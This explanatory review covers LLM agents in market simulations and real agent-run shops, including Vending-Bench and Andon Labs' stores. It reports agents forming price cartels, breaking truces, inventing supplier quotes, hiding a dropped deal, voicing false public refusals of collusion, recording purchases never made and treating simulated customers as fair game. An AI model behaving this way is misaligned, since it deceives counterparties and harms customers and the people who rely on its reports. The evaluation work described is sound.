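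Agents are similarly hasty in other settings. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) had agents repeatedly choose which of two other agents should do a task. In most runs, they settled on one within a few rounds and kept choosing it for the rest of the 50, even when it was the worse one. In the three-buyer negotiations of Liu and colleagues, untrained sellers likewise tended to pursue the highest bid so far. In one negotiation, a trained seller instead began by quoting its list price of $34.99 to all three buyers, and the richest buyer raised its bid from $10.45 to $18.00 in one step.

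### More options, worse choices

In Magentic Marketplace, giving buyer agents more search results reduced the total benefit to customers, even though the agents could ignore the extra results. When the number of results rose from 3 to 100, the benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Microsoft reports the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 as from 1,800 to 600. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result probably understates what the model could do.

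Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but didn't choose better. Bansal and colleagues suggest that longer lists of businesses lead agents to contact more unsuitable ones, whose offers may arrive first. An agent that accepts early offers then buys the wrong thing. Bansal and colleagues didn't test this explanation separately, but it fits the large losses, since buying the wrong thing leaves the customer much worse off than paying slightly too much.

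### Buyer agents in 2026

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, is the closest later test, though it doesn't repeat the first-offer experiment. Its agents shopped on simulated websites where exactly one product was best for each request. Each site had a neutral version and a version that promoted other products through advertisements, search rankings, fees revealed late and similar methods. The products and their final prices were the same in both.

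Across five families of models, agents bought the best product 79% of the time on the neutral sites and 17% of the time on the other sites. In the hardest test, GPT-5.6 Sol had to choose among 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. It found the best one 90% of the time on the neutral site. On the other site it failed all 50 times, stopping on the first page each time.

This study measures the failure to use alternatives more directly than any of the market simulations, because Li and colleagues know which product was best and which pages the agent opened. The agent's results on the neutral site also show that it could solve the problem. On the non-neutral site, it stopped looking because the site had already shown it acceptable products.

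Agents didn't always choose the best product they saw. When Li and colleagues moved one inferior product to an advertisement near the top of the page, the share of agents that looked at it rose from 75% to 100%, but the share that bought it rose from 0% to 80%. In 23 other cases, an agent found the best product but rejected it after misreading or forgetting a fact, most often the price.

Newer models resist promotion better. In an easier test on a site that promoted products, models using little reasoning bought the best product 0% of the time with GPT-5, 12% with GPT-5.5 and 52% with GPT-5.6 Sol. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol bought it 90% of the time. A program that made GPT-5.6 Sol write down the customer's aims before browsing and check its choice before buying raised its success rate in the hardest test from 0% to 80%.

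Recent buyer agents also compare sellers well when their descriptions differ. In *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose among ten real tools that collect data from Amazon. The researchers had run every tool beforehand, so they knew which ones could answer each question. When given the vendors' own descriptions, the agents chose a tool that could answer the question in 87–89% of cases, compared with 28% for a random choice.

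Seller agents then rewrote the descriptions over 19 rounds. They could see every rival's description and how often buyers had chosen it, and their only instruction was to get chosen more. Agents based on Gemini 3.8 Flash copied the most popular rivals' descriptions and claimed features that their own tools lacked. Once the descriptions looked alike, the buyers mostly picked whichever tool came first in the list, and their success rate fell to about 30%. With sellers based on four other models, the descriptions stayed distinct and buyers chose about as well as before.

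The buyers in this experiment did not overlook their alternatives, but the sellers had made them impossible to tell apart. The copying sellers had also attended closely to their rivals, which helped the worst tools. Buyers had never chosen these tools before, but now chose them for a quarter to two fifths of all questions.

### What a seller can charge a buyer that doesn't compare

A buyer's alternatives limit a seller's price only if the buyer would use them. Suppose three restaurants can each supply a meal for $10, and customers value it at $20. If every buyer agent compares all three offers, competition pushes the price towards $10. If every buyer agent accepts the first offer that leaves its customer better off, each restaurant can charge almost $20, because an agent that receives its offer first never considers the others.

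Now suppose that 80% of buyers take the first offer, each restaurant is equally likely to be first, and the other 20% buy from the cheapest. A restaurant that charges $20 for a meal that costs it $10 still sells to 27% of buyers, so it makes a profit of $2.67 for each buyer in the market. A restaurant with the lowest price sells to 47%, so it has to charge at least $15.71 to make the same profit. No restaurant gains by charging less than that, even though it could still cover its costs. If only 60% of buyers take the first offer, the lowest price worth charging is $13.33.

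Actual buyer agents might not accept such high prices. In Magentic Marketplace, the buyers had access to the average cost of what they were looking for. Bansal and colleagues didn't raise the first offer to see when a buyer would wait for the next one. That threshold would be the buyer's effective reservation price, and it could be well above the best price on the market.

A seller agent that charges $16 while a rival charges $14 may therefore be right about its customers, even though it seems to have overlooked the rival. To find out whether it has, an investigator would need to know how its buyers choose as well as what else they could buy. A seller that understood such buyers would also try to answer them faster, since being first could bring in more sales than a lower price.

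## Simulated vending businesses run for a year

The sellers in those markets had little to do except choose products, set prices and answer customers. Someone who runs a real business also orders stock, pays bills and deals with complaints, and can easily overlook a rival's price. Andon Labs' two vending simulations test agents under these conditions. In Vending-Bench 2 the agent is the only seller, and in Vending-Bench Arena several agents compete.

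### One machine and no rivals

In Vending-Bench 2, the agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its machine's location. If it fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early. Andon Labs tells the agent in its prompt that it will be "judged solely on" its bank account balance at the end of the year.

An agent can easily forget things over a year. It can see at most 69,000 tokens of its history at once, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark. An agent writes 60 to 100 million tokens in a run, so by the end it can see about a thousandth of what it has written.

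The customers are a set of formulas. In the original Vending-Bench, Backlund and Petersson gave each product a fixed reference price and a price elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond when the agent's price differs from the reference price. If a soda has a reference price of $2.00 and an elasticity of 1.5 (invented figures), charging $2.20 reduces sales by about 15%. The reference price represents everything else customers could buy nearby, so an agent can find a good price by watching its own sales, without checking other sellers' prices.

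Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoVend*, built a larger simulation in which one agent runs 20 machines for 180 days. They based it on six months of sales from 99 real machines. There are no rival sellers, but customers can buy nothing. Expected sales at a machine are proportional to

U × W/(U + W),

where W is the total appeal of its products at their current prices and U is the weight of buying nothing.

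In this model, customers of a well-stocked machine have little reason to leave. Filling a typical machine with the most popular products makes W about 16 times as large, far above U. Under the published settings, doubling every price on such a machine would lose only 11–23% of sales, depending on the site. Real customers would probably walk to the nearest shop instead. The prompt sets some price limits, which may rule out such an increase. Shi and colleagues chose the price elasticities themselves and did not check them against real sales.

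Four of the five language model agents tested earned less than a simple program that followed fixed rules for managing stock. The five included recent models such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The agents' difficulties included managing stock and the cost of restocking visits, which have little to do with competitors.

### Several machines on one street

In the Arena, the agents can email, pay and trade with each other, but Andon Labs scores each one on its own balance. Customers care so much about price that a seller charging slightly more than a rival for the same drink can lose nearly all its sales.

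In July 2026, Andon Labs published results for Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The agents were told that their machines would stand next to each other on a busy tourist street, according to Sizov (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, a Ukrainian version of a report by the news site TechCrunch. Each agent received the others' email addresses under human names, and knew that the others were language models but not which ones. The agents could also write to their "management", which always replied that it might or might not act on their report, and never did.

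The Arena tests whether an agent keeps track of its rivals' prices among its other work. It doesn't test whether the agent discovers that it has rivals, because agents are told about them. Agents can evidently find out what their rivals charge, since Opus 5 complained about a price cut by Sol the day after it happened. A sudden drop in an agent's own sales is also a strong clue that a rival has cut its prices.

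### The Coke that stopped selling

Claude Opus 4.8 ignored that clue in May 2026. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes a "premium positioning" case in which the model kept its Coke price well above its competitors' prices after sales had stopped.

A can of Coke is the same in every machine, and these machines stood side by side, so the agent had nothing extra to justify a premium, as a pleasant café might. Even if it had good reason to try a higher price at first, the lack of sales should have led it to reconsider. It could have tested its theory cheaply by matching its competitors' price for a day.

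Opus 4.8 could think about its rivals. In one episode it joined a cartel, raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%, and confirmed that both other sellers had gone along. It also frequently threatened a price war against agents that cut their prices below the agreed level, and warned one of them that Opus and another seller had "far deeper reserves" and could outlast it. To make that threat, Opus had to notice the price cut and consider how long its rival's money would last. Yet when it priced the Coke, it didn't take into account the much simpler fact that customers could buy the same can for less next door.

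Memory problems may have contributed. Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort from "Max" to "High". At Max, it wrote about five times as much reasoning, which filled its context window faster, so the program had to condense its history more than twice as often. It also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and accumulated a dozen overlapping notes.

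Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson suggested another cause in a 2026 talk, linking the model's poor results to Anthropic's decision to remove a part of its training meant to develop business skills. Neither explanation is specifically about the Coke. The agent performed better overall at lower effort, but that doesn't show whether it priced better against rivals.

### One cent below the agreed price

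GPT-5.6 Sol made much better use of its rivals' prices. According to TechCrunch, quoted in Reece (2026), all three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. It promised that they would all sell out within a couple of days. When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14.

If the three sellers had split the customers equally at $2.15, each would have earned about $0.22 per customer on the street. By charging one cent less and taking every customer, Sol could earn $0.64, almost three times as much. The agreement made this possible by keeping the other two at a known, profitable price. Without it, Sol would have had to undercut whatever prices they chose next, and competition could have pushed the price towards $1.50.

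A price of $2.14 is hard to explain unless Sol predicted that its rivals would keep their word for a while and that customers would switch to save a cent. This makes it much better evidence that Sol was modelling its situation than a high price in a two-seller market would be, since a high price could come from collusion or from ignoring the rival.

Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Sol's promise was therefore false, at least for water, since a one-cent cut would have made little difference if everyone had been about to sell out. Sizov reports that Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but said it would not report Sol to management, because undercutting was competition, not fraud. Opus 5 then lowered its own price to $2.14. Sol, which had broken the agreement first, asked management to fine or disqualify Opus 5 for doing the same.

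Opus 5 correctly identified why it had lost its customers and made the smallest price cut that could win some of them back. Opus 4.8 had failed to do this with its Coke two months earlier. But Opus 4.8 had faced different opponents, and one good response doesn't show how often a model responds well.

### Cartels and broken promises

TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, coordinating prices with its competitors in these simulations. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games and broke 11 truces across its runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 noted that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed minimum prices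 and a division of products between sellers.

According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Opus 5 once dropped a deal with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week, during which Kimi K3 faced low prices from both rivals. Secrecy helps the seller that drops the deal because the gain lasts only while the other seller keeps its price up and doesn't check its rivals' prices. Kimi K3 could have protected itself by comparing those prices with what its rivals had promised.

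Opus 5 also tried to supply its competitors. Vending Times, a trade publication, reports that it set itself up as a wholesaler, and TechFeed reports that it offered bulk discounts to competitors that followed its retail pricing terms. Suppose a rival pays $1.50 a bottle elsewhere and sells at $2.15. If Opus 5 supplies it at $1.35 on condition that it never charges less than $2.15, the rival earns $0.80 on each sale, up from $0.65. But Opus 5 can now charge $2.14 and take most of the customers, and the rival can't match that price without losing the discount.

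Claude Fable 5 considered a similar plan in June 2026. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes the model's reasoning about "locking him into a dependent relationship" in which it would control the supply chain. A seller with only one supplier has poor alternatives, and both agents apparently understood that they could gain power over a rival by making its alternatives worse.

### Why a cartel may help the seller that stays out

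In five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 was the only agent to propose a cartel, but it finished last. Opus 4.8 accepted some of its proposals, and GPT-5.5 accepted none.

In theory, a seller outside a cartel can gain more than its members, because it can undercut them by a cent without breaking any promise. GPT-5.5 may have gained this way, but the results don't include the prices it charged while the others were cooperating. Fable 5 was also worse at running the business, with solo results well below those of Claude Opus 4.7 at every level of reasoning effort.

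An agent can also keep prices high without making an agreement. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes how Fable 5 replied to a cartel invitation that it "can't and won't" agree to fix prices, but wrote in its private reasoning that matching the others' higher prices would probably maximise profit for everyone. An observer who saw only its prices couldn't have known whether it had chosen not to undercut the others or had failed to notice that it could. Its reasoning shows that it considered undercutting and decided against it.

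Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, and the share of those emails about coordination was more than twice as high. In other business simulations that Andon Labs runs internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

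### Finding another supplier, or inventing one

An agent that runs a vending machine also buys from suppliers, and it can negotiate by citing another supplier's quote or simply by asking for a lower price. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that when suppliers quoted $1.50 for a can of soda, Gemini 3 Pro asked for $0.50 to $0.60. Some models cited real quotes. Andon Labs found that the prices GPT-5.5 cited to suppliers were accurate.

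Other models made up price quotes. Language models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time or the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose. By this standard, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 all lied to suppliers in the September 2026 tests.

On the sixth day of the simulated year, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00 per soda, when it was really paying $1.35. If the supplier matched the false price and the agent sold the soda for $2.50, the agent's profit on each can would rise from $1.15 to $1.50, or by 30%.

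Grok 4.7 did nearly the same thing. It asked a wholesaler that charged $2.55 whether it could match $2.45. Two steps later, it told another supplier that it already had an offer of $2.45, when it had only asked for that price.

In another run, Opus 5.5's reasoning shows how it arrived at its false figures. On day 200, it estimated that it had been paying about 1.2 times a benchmark price for each product, and decided to aim for about 0.95 times the benchmark, which is about 79% of what it had been paying. It then sent a new supplier a long list of prices that it said its previous distributor had charged. Every figure was 78–80% of what it had really paid. It also said that the distributor had supplied it "for months", when it had done so for about three weeks.

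The agent had therefore based its lie on an estimate of normal wholesale prices, which takes more understanding than picking a number at random. But it claimed nearly the same discount on soda, water, crisps and sweets. A supplier's margins probably differ between these products, so an agent that had thought about this supplier's costs would have varied the discount. Its email also said that the previous distributor had just closed, so the agent could use the list to suggest a fair price but not to threaten to buy from that distributor instead.

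A supplier's acceptance of a false quote is also weak evidence of the agent's skill. In the original benchmark, GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' replies. A real wholesaler might ask to see an invoice, or might know roughly what its competitors charge.

Agents also have to judge which suppliers are honest. Opus 4.8 did this badly, and in one run it sent more than $9,000 to a supplier that had talked it into an expensive "membership". In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agentic settings, for instance against prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in text the model reads. A supplier's false promise is a different trick, but both exploit an agent's trust in what it reads.

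### Understanding rivals and being willing to deceive them

The results show that a model's willingness to lie or form cartels need not match its understanding of its market. Lies and cartels are easy to notice in an agent's emails, so they can make a model look unusually perceptive about that market.

| Model | Tested (2026) | Dealings with rivals | Dealings with suppliers | Result in the Arena |
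|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April to June | Never accepted a cartel | Cited real prices | Beat Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | Joined and enforced cartels | No lies found | Behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | Started every cartel | Invented a lower quote | Last of three |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | Rejected collusion about 30 times | Invented quotes | $8,094 |
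| GPT-6 Sol | September | Did not collude | Invented a quote, kept goods it had not paid for | $10,530, won three of four games |
| Grok 4.7 | September | Did not collude, but lied to rivals | Invented a quote | $7,930 |

Unlike its predecessor, Opus 5.5 never took part in a cartel, though it was still willing to lie to suppliers. It considered collusion about thirty times, so it must have repeatedly recognised that its competitors' prices mattered and that they might agree to raise them. Its refusal to collude therefore doesn't show that it paid less attention to competitors.

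Models have refused to collude for different reasons. Opus 4.8 once declined to fix prices because it was "risky and probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to collude, saying that integrity mattered more than short-term profit. Both refusals required the model to understand what colluding would achieve.

The simulation may also affect how willing agents are to misbehave. Opus 4.8 often recognised that it was in one, and Fable 5 considered withholding a payment to a customer because the customer was only "part of the simulation". Petersson acknowledged in his talk that this makes it hard to know how the agents would treat real people. The problem matters less for judging whether agents understand their rivals, because an agent that doesn't believe its rivals are real still has to predict their prices to win.

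### How much the scores depend on either

GPT-6 Astra has the highest score in Vending-Bench 2, an average of $15,515, and Andon Labs reports that it never lied. Opus 5.5 invented price quotes and averaged $9,235. The false $1.00 quote clearly saved money, but lower supplier prices are only one source of profit, and an agent can get them honestly.

*GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (Blockchain.News, April 2026) reports another success for an honest agent. It relays a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which said that GPT-5.5 had won with "clean tactics" while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. GPT-5.5 does worse than Opus 4.7 when each runs its business alone, averaging $7,524 on the solo leaderboard against $10,937. If the Arena result is more than luck, GPT-5.5 was better at something that matters only when there are rivals. It might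 have set better prices or gained from staying out of cartels.

The September results are less informative about this. GPT-6 Sol won three of its four games, but if three equally good agents play four games, one of them will win at least three about a third of the time. Its average lead of more than $2,400 makes luck a less likely explanation, as does its solo score. But the solo score also suggests that Sol won largely because it was good at running a vending machine:

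| Model | Average alone | Average in the Arena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

Opus 5.5 lost the smallest share of its income when it had competitors. This could be because it handled them well, or because an agent that earns less alone has less to lose. It could also be chance, since each model had six solo runs and four Arena games.

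Competition was also milder than the simplest theory predicts. In that theory, customers always buy the cheapest drink and every machine can serve all of them, so a price war leaves the sellers with almost no profit. The three agents instead ended with a combined $26,554, 84% more than Sol earned alone. Either the Arena has more customers than the solo simulation, or a single machine can't hold enough stock to serve everyone. If stock is the limit, a more expensive seller still gets customers whenever the cheaper machine runs out, so an agent can earn a fair amount while paying little attention to its rivals' prices.

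Small gaps on the solo leaderboard mean little because runs of the same model can differ greatly. In Backlund and Petersson's original tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, but its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. Andon Labs lists Opus 5 at $11,182 ± $2,094 and Opus 4.7 at $10,937 ± $1,181. GPT-6 Astra's lead over both is much clearer.

Arena scores are even harder to compare, because each model's result depends on its opponents. Opus 5 played against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, while Opus 5.5 played against GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7. The number of cartels also depends partly on which opponents are there to accept an invitation.

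Some news reports also confused the two tests. Opus 5 averaged $11,182 when it ran a machine alone, but Vending Times gave this as the highest balance in the competition between Opus 5, Sol and Kimi K3. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reported that the model had won with this profit by lying and breaking deals. The figure isn't evidence that Opus 5 gained by deceiving rivals, because it comes from the test in which Opus 5 had no rivals.

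All of the Arena evidence comes from one company, Andon Labs. Epoch AI also publishes Vending-Bench 2 scores, but it copies them from Andon Labs' leaderboard, so they don't confirm the results independently. Shi and colleagues list the original Vending-Bench as not publicly released, which makes it harder for others to repeat the tests. Repeating them is also expensive. One simulated year with Opus 5.5 costs about $476 in fees, so thirty solo runs of that model alone would cost more than $14,000.

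## Shops and online businesses run by agents in the real world

In the vending simulations, customers can buy only from the machines the programmers included. Real customers can also go to another shop, order online, ask a chatbot or open the staff fridge, and the agent may not be told. Since 2025, Andon Labs has put agents in charge of office shops, a boutique, a café and fifteen online businesses. Each is a single case with no comparison group.

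### The office shop in 2025

Anthropic's shop in San Francisco was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic has since replaced, ran it in the spring of 2025. Anthropic staff requested products over Slack. Andon Labs employees restocked the shop and, without the agent's knowledge, also acted as its wholesaler.

The agent kept its Coke Zero at $3.00 after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge had it for free. When it read the message, it must have failed either to work out how the free cans would affect demand or to act on that. Later, it may have forgotten the message. Anthropic doesn't report the agent's reasoning, how many cans it sold or how often the fridge was empty, so we can't be sure that the price was a mistake.

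The agent may also have neglected its prices in general. It raised a price because of high demand only once, when it increased the price of Sumo, a citrus fruit, from $2.50 to $2.95. An agent that rarely revises its prices will fail to adjust them for shortages as well as for free substitutes.

A customer offered the agent $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the United States. The agent replied that it would keep the request in mind for future stock decisions, and so passed up a profit of about $85. With the Coke, it had charged too much to customers who had a free alternative. This time it may not have known the online price, because the customer's message mentioned only the $100. It could have looked the price up, since it had quickly found two suppliers when someone asked for a Dutch chocolate milk.

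The agent should have found the $100 offer odd, because a customer who could order the drink online for $15 had little reason to pay much more than that plus something for the trouble of ordering. Either the customer didn't know the online price or, since Anthropic's staff enjoyed testing the agent, the offer wasn't serious. In both cases, the agent could have asked for the money before placing the order.

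The third episode concerned a 25% discount for Anthropic employees. One of them pointed out that employees made up 99% of the customers. A discount for one group makes sense if that group is more likely than other customers to go elsewhere, but this one applied to almost everyone and so lowered the shop's average price by nearly a quarter. On an item that cost $2.00 and sold for $3.00 (invented figures), it would have cut the profit from $1.00 to $0.25.

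The agent called this "an excellent point", described the problem correctly, and later announced that it would end discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. It had evidently understood the fact and its implications, so it must have either lost track of the fact or failed to stick to its decision. Anthropic reports that memory was a substantial problem in this phase, which supports the first explanation. But customers also kept asking for discounts, and the agent may have remembered its plan and given in.

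Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. This explains the discounts better than the other two episodes, because a shopkeeper who only wanted to please customers would have ordered the Irn-Bru and either cut the price of the Coke or sent people to the fridge. In each case, a customer gave the agent valuable information about the market, but that information had no lasting effect on what the shop sold or charged.

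The agent did bring up its own alternatives. At the end of March 2025, it imagined a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee told it that no such person existed, it threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". It was badly confused that night, and claimed to have visited the Simpsons' home address, so the threat is weak evidence about its judgement. But it is consistent with the supplier negotiations, where agents readily threaten to use another supplier without showing that they have considered where else their customers could buy.

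### Where the later profits came from

By December 2025, the business had a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, and weekly losses had become rare. Anthropic had replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5. It had also given the agent a web browser for checking prices and comparing suppliers, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. New instructions required the agent to research a product's price and delivery time before quoting. A second agent, named Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and ruled out any price with a margin under 50%.

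Anthropic made many changes at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. But most of them help an agent avoid selling below cost, which caused the biggest loss in the first phase. Anthropic considers the research requirement one of the most effective changes, and found that it tended to raise prices. An agent that had begun to consider what else its customers could buy would probably have lowered some prices too, starting with any drink that was also in the staff fridge, but Anthropic doesn't describe any such cuts.

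The 50% rule is a form of cost-plus pricing, so it takes no account of the fridge. If the margin is a share of the selling price, as is usual, the agent had to charge at least twice what it paid. The browser could have shown the agent what customers would pay if they bought online instead, but Anthropic mentions it mainly as a way to find and compare suppliers. Cost control therefore explains the profits better than an improved understanding of customers does.

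Even the cost rules were loosely enforced. After the chief executive, Seymour Cash, arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite its chief executive.

Part of the profit came from goods without close substitutes. A third agent, Clothius, made T-shirts, hats and stress balls to order, many of them at a decent profit. Selling goods that the free staff fridge lacks is a good way to compete with it, but the idea didn't come from the shop agent. Staff had asked for such products, and Anthropic created Clothius to supply them. Similarly, some metal cubes became profitable largely because Andon Labs bought a machine to engrave them.

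### Gold, onions and a security guard

Some staff also tried to buy gold bars from the agent for less than their market value. Gold has a public price, and dealers will buy it at close to that price. If the shop sells a $1,000 bar for $900, the customer can immediately resell it to a dealer for a profit of nearly $100. The shop could have sold the bar to the same dealer. An agent that considered these alternatives would question why anyone wanted to buy gold from an office snack shop rather than a dealer.

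Anthropic doesn't report whether any of these attempts succeeded. A refusal would have been weak evidence that the agent understood the trick, because the 50% rule protects the shop even if the agent doesn't understand it. Under that rule, the agent would have had to charge $2,000 for a bar that cost $1,000, and no one would have bought it.

The agents did worse when a product engineer asked for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash found wholesale prices of $0.50 to $0.80 a pound and proposed fixing the price of 400 pounds at $0.65. The shop would pay the engineer the difference if the January price was higher, and the engineer would pay the shop if it was lower. At $0.80 the shop would have owed $60. Seymour Cash asked for no fee for taking this risk, despite its own rule on margins, and didn't ask in its message whether the engineer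 had reason to expect a price rise. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that onion futures are illegal in the United States.

The agent made its clearest mistake about someone else's outside option when an employee reported thefts from the shop's fridge. It tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. The employee already had a job at Anthropic, and any law-abiding employer in the state would have had to pay more. The agent probably knew the approximate minimum wage from its training, and it could have looked it up. This makes the offer a better example of neglect than the Irn-Bru case, where the agent may never have known the online price.

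These customers were playing, and Anthropic encouraged them to look for weaknesses. It also lent the shop to *Wall Street Journal* reporters, who, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock. The record therefore contains many strange offers and few ordinary price decisions. Anthropic found that the agent had become much better at dealing with customers who acted in good faith, as most customers of a normal shop would.

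The office business kept improving. In June 2026, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told *Fortune* that he didn't think humans could do much better, but he didn't offer a comparison with a human shopkeeper (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). In a trial for the magazine's conference, about 25 journalists sent requests to another Andon Labs agent at once. It lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. An agent that busy could also lose track of a remark about a substitute, such as a free fridge.

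### A boutique and a café

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a store, Andon Market, in San Francisco's wealthy Cow Hollow district. The company gave Luna, an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a budget of $100,000 and the task of making a profit. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that the store sells games, tote bags, books and household goods at prices Luna sets. Shoppers can find most of these things elsewhere, so the store would be a good place to see whether an agent checks what nearby shops charge.

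The best record of Luna's thinking on this point is *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post from the store's thirteenth day. Luna wrote of making pricing decisions when the cost of goods "conflicts with market positioning", which suggests that it considered something besides cost. But the post mentions no competitor or price, and Claude Opus 4.8 used much the same language about the Coke that nobody was buying. Luna was also answering critics in public, which gave it a reason to sound like an experienced retailer.

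Luna was more perceptive in the post about why customers came. It agreed with a critic that some of them were curious about a shop run by an AI, and wrote that novelty would bring people in only once. Nearby shops could sell them a candle but couldn't satisfy that curiosity. In September 2026, Slashdot linked to a local journalist's report of visiting the store, which had no customers and was losing money fast. That fits Luna's prediction, though it was only one visit.

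Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened in the same month under Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini. By mid-May it had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setup, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no menu item used, and on some days it forgot to order bread. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the limited context window, because Mona forgot old orders once they fell outside it. The information Mona lost was about its own stock, not another café.

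Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* describes the café as struggling in Stockholm's "competitive coffee trade", and later figures suggest that customers went elsewhere. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café now makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that the cost of running the language model often matches or exceeds the day's revenue. In its first month the café took at least $200 a day. Ten customers would have to spend $20 each to match that, so sales have almost certainly fallen a long way. Other cafés may have been cheaper or better, or people may have lost interest in a café run by an AI. The sales figures can't show which, or whether Mona ever compared its prices with those of other cafés.

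### Fifteen online businesses

Make Me a Million-Bench gave agents much more freedom. Three models each started five online businesses on November 30, 2026, with $1,000 per business, and ran them for 77 hours. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, a website, email and a browser. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), agents could not send unsolicited messages, had to make refunds easy and had to deliver within 24 hours. They also had to sell something that a customer could not get by asking a chatbot.

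This table combines the results for each business on Andon Labs' page with the revenue that Faisal reports:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Total loss | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,013 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,282 | $256 |

The chatbot rule names a free substitute and tells the agent what to do about it, much like telling new shopkeepers about the staff fridge and forbidding them to sell cola. An agent that follows the rule shows that it can judge what chatbots offer, but not that it would have thought of them unprompted.

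Fable's Rescheck Desk made four sales of energy-code reports, which builders need for permits, for a total of $316, or about $79 each. The US Department of Energy has long offered free software called REScheck for preparing these reports. The customers presumably paid to avoid learning the software and doing the work themselves. The name of the business suggests that Fable took the free software into account and sold convenience, as a seller competing with a free substitute should.

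Fable's other main source of revenue was Same Day Funeral Programs, which took $338 from two orders. A family that needs printed programmes by tomorrow has few alternatives, so it may accept a high price. But promising speed wasn't enough by itself. Fable's Translated by Tomorrow made one sale, and Gemini's DayRun Print made none. With so few orders, the success of Fable's two better ideas could as easily be due to luck as to sound judgement about where customers lacked alternatives.

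Faisal does not describe any agent checking a competitor's prices or products, although every agent had a browser. Some may have done so while choosing their ideas. All twelve sales in the benchmark came through Google Ads. Only 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. Those who clicked but didn't buy may have found a better offer, or they may not have trusted a three-day-old website.

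Competitors also affect what an advertiser pays, because Google auctions its advertising space. Fable's five businesses spent about $1,700 in total, or $155 per sale, while the average order brought in $63. If 4% of visitors had bought something at the same prices, revenue would have been around $1,640, still slightly less than the spending. So even with a better website, Fable would have needed to pay less for each visitor or charge higher prices to make a profit.

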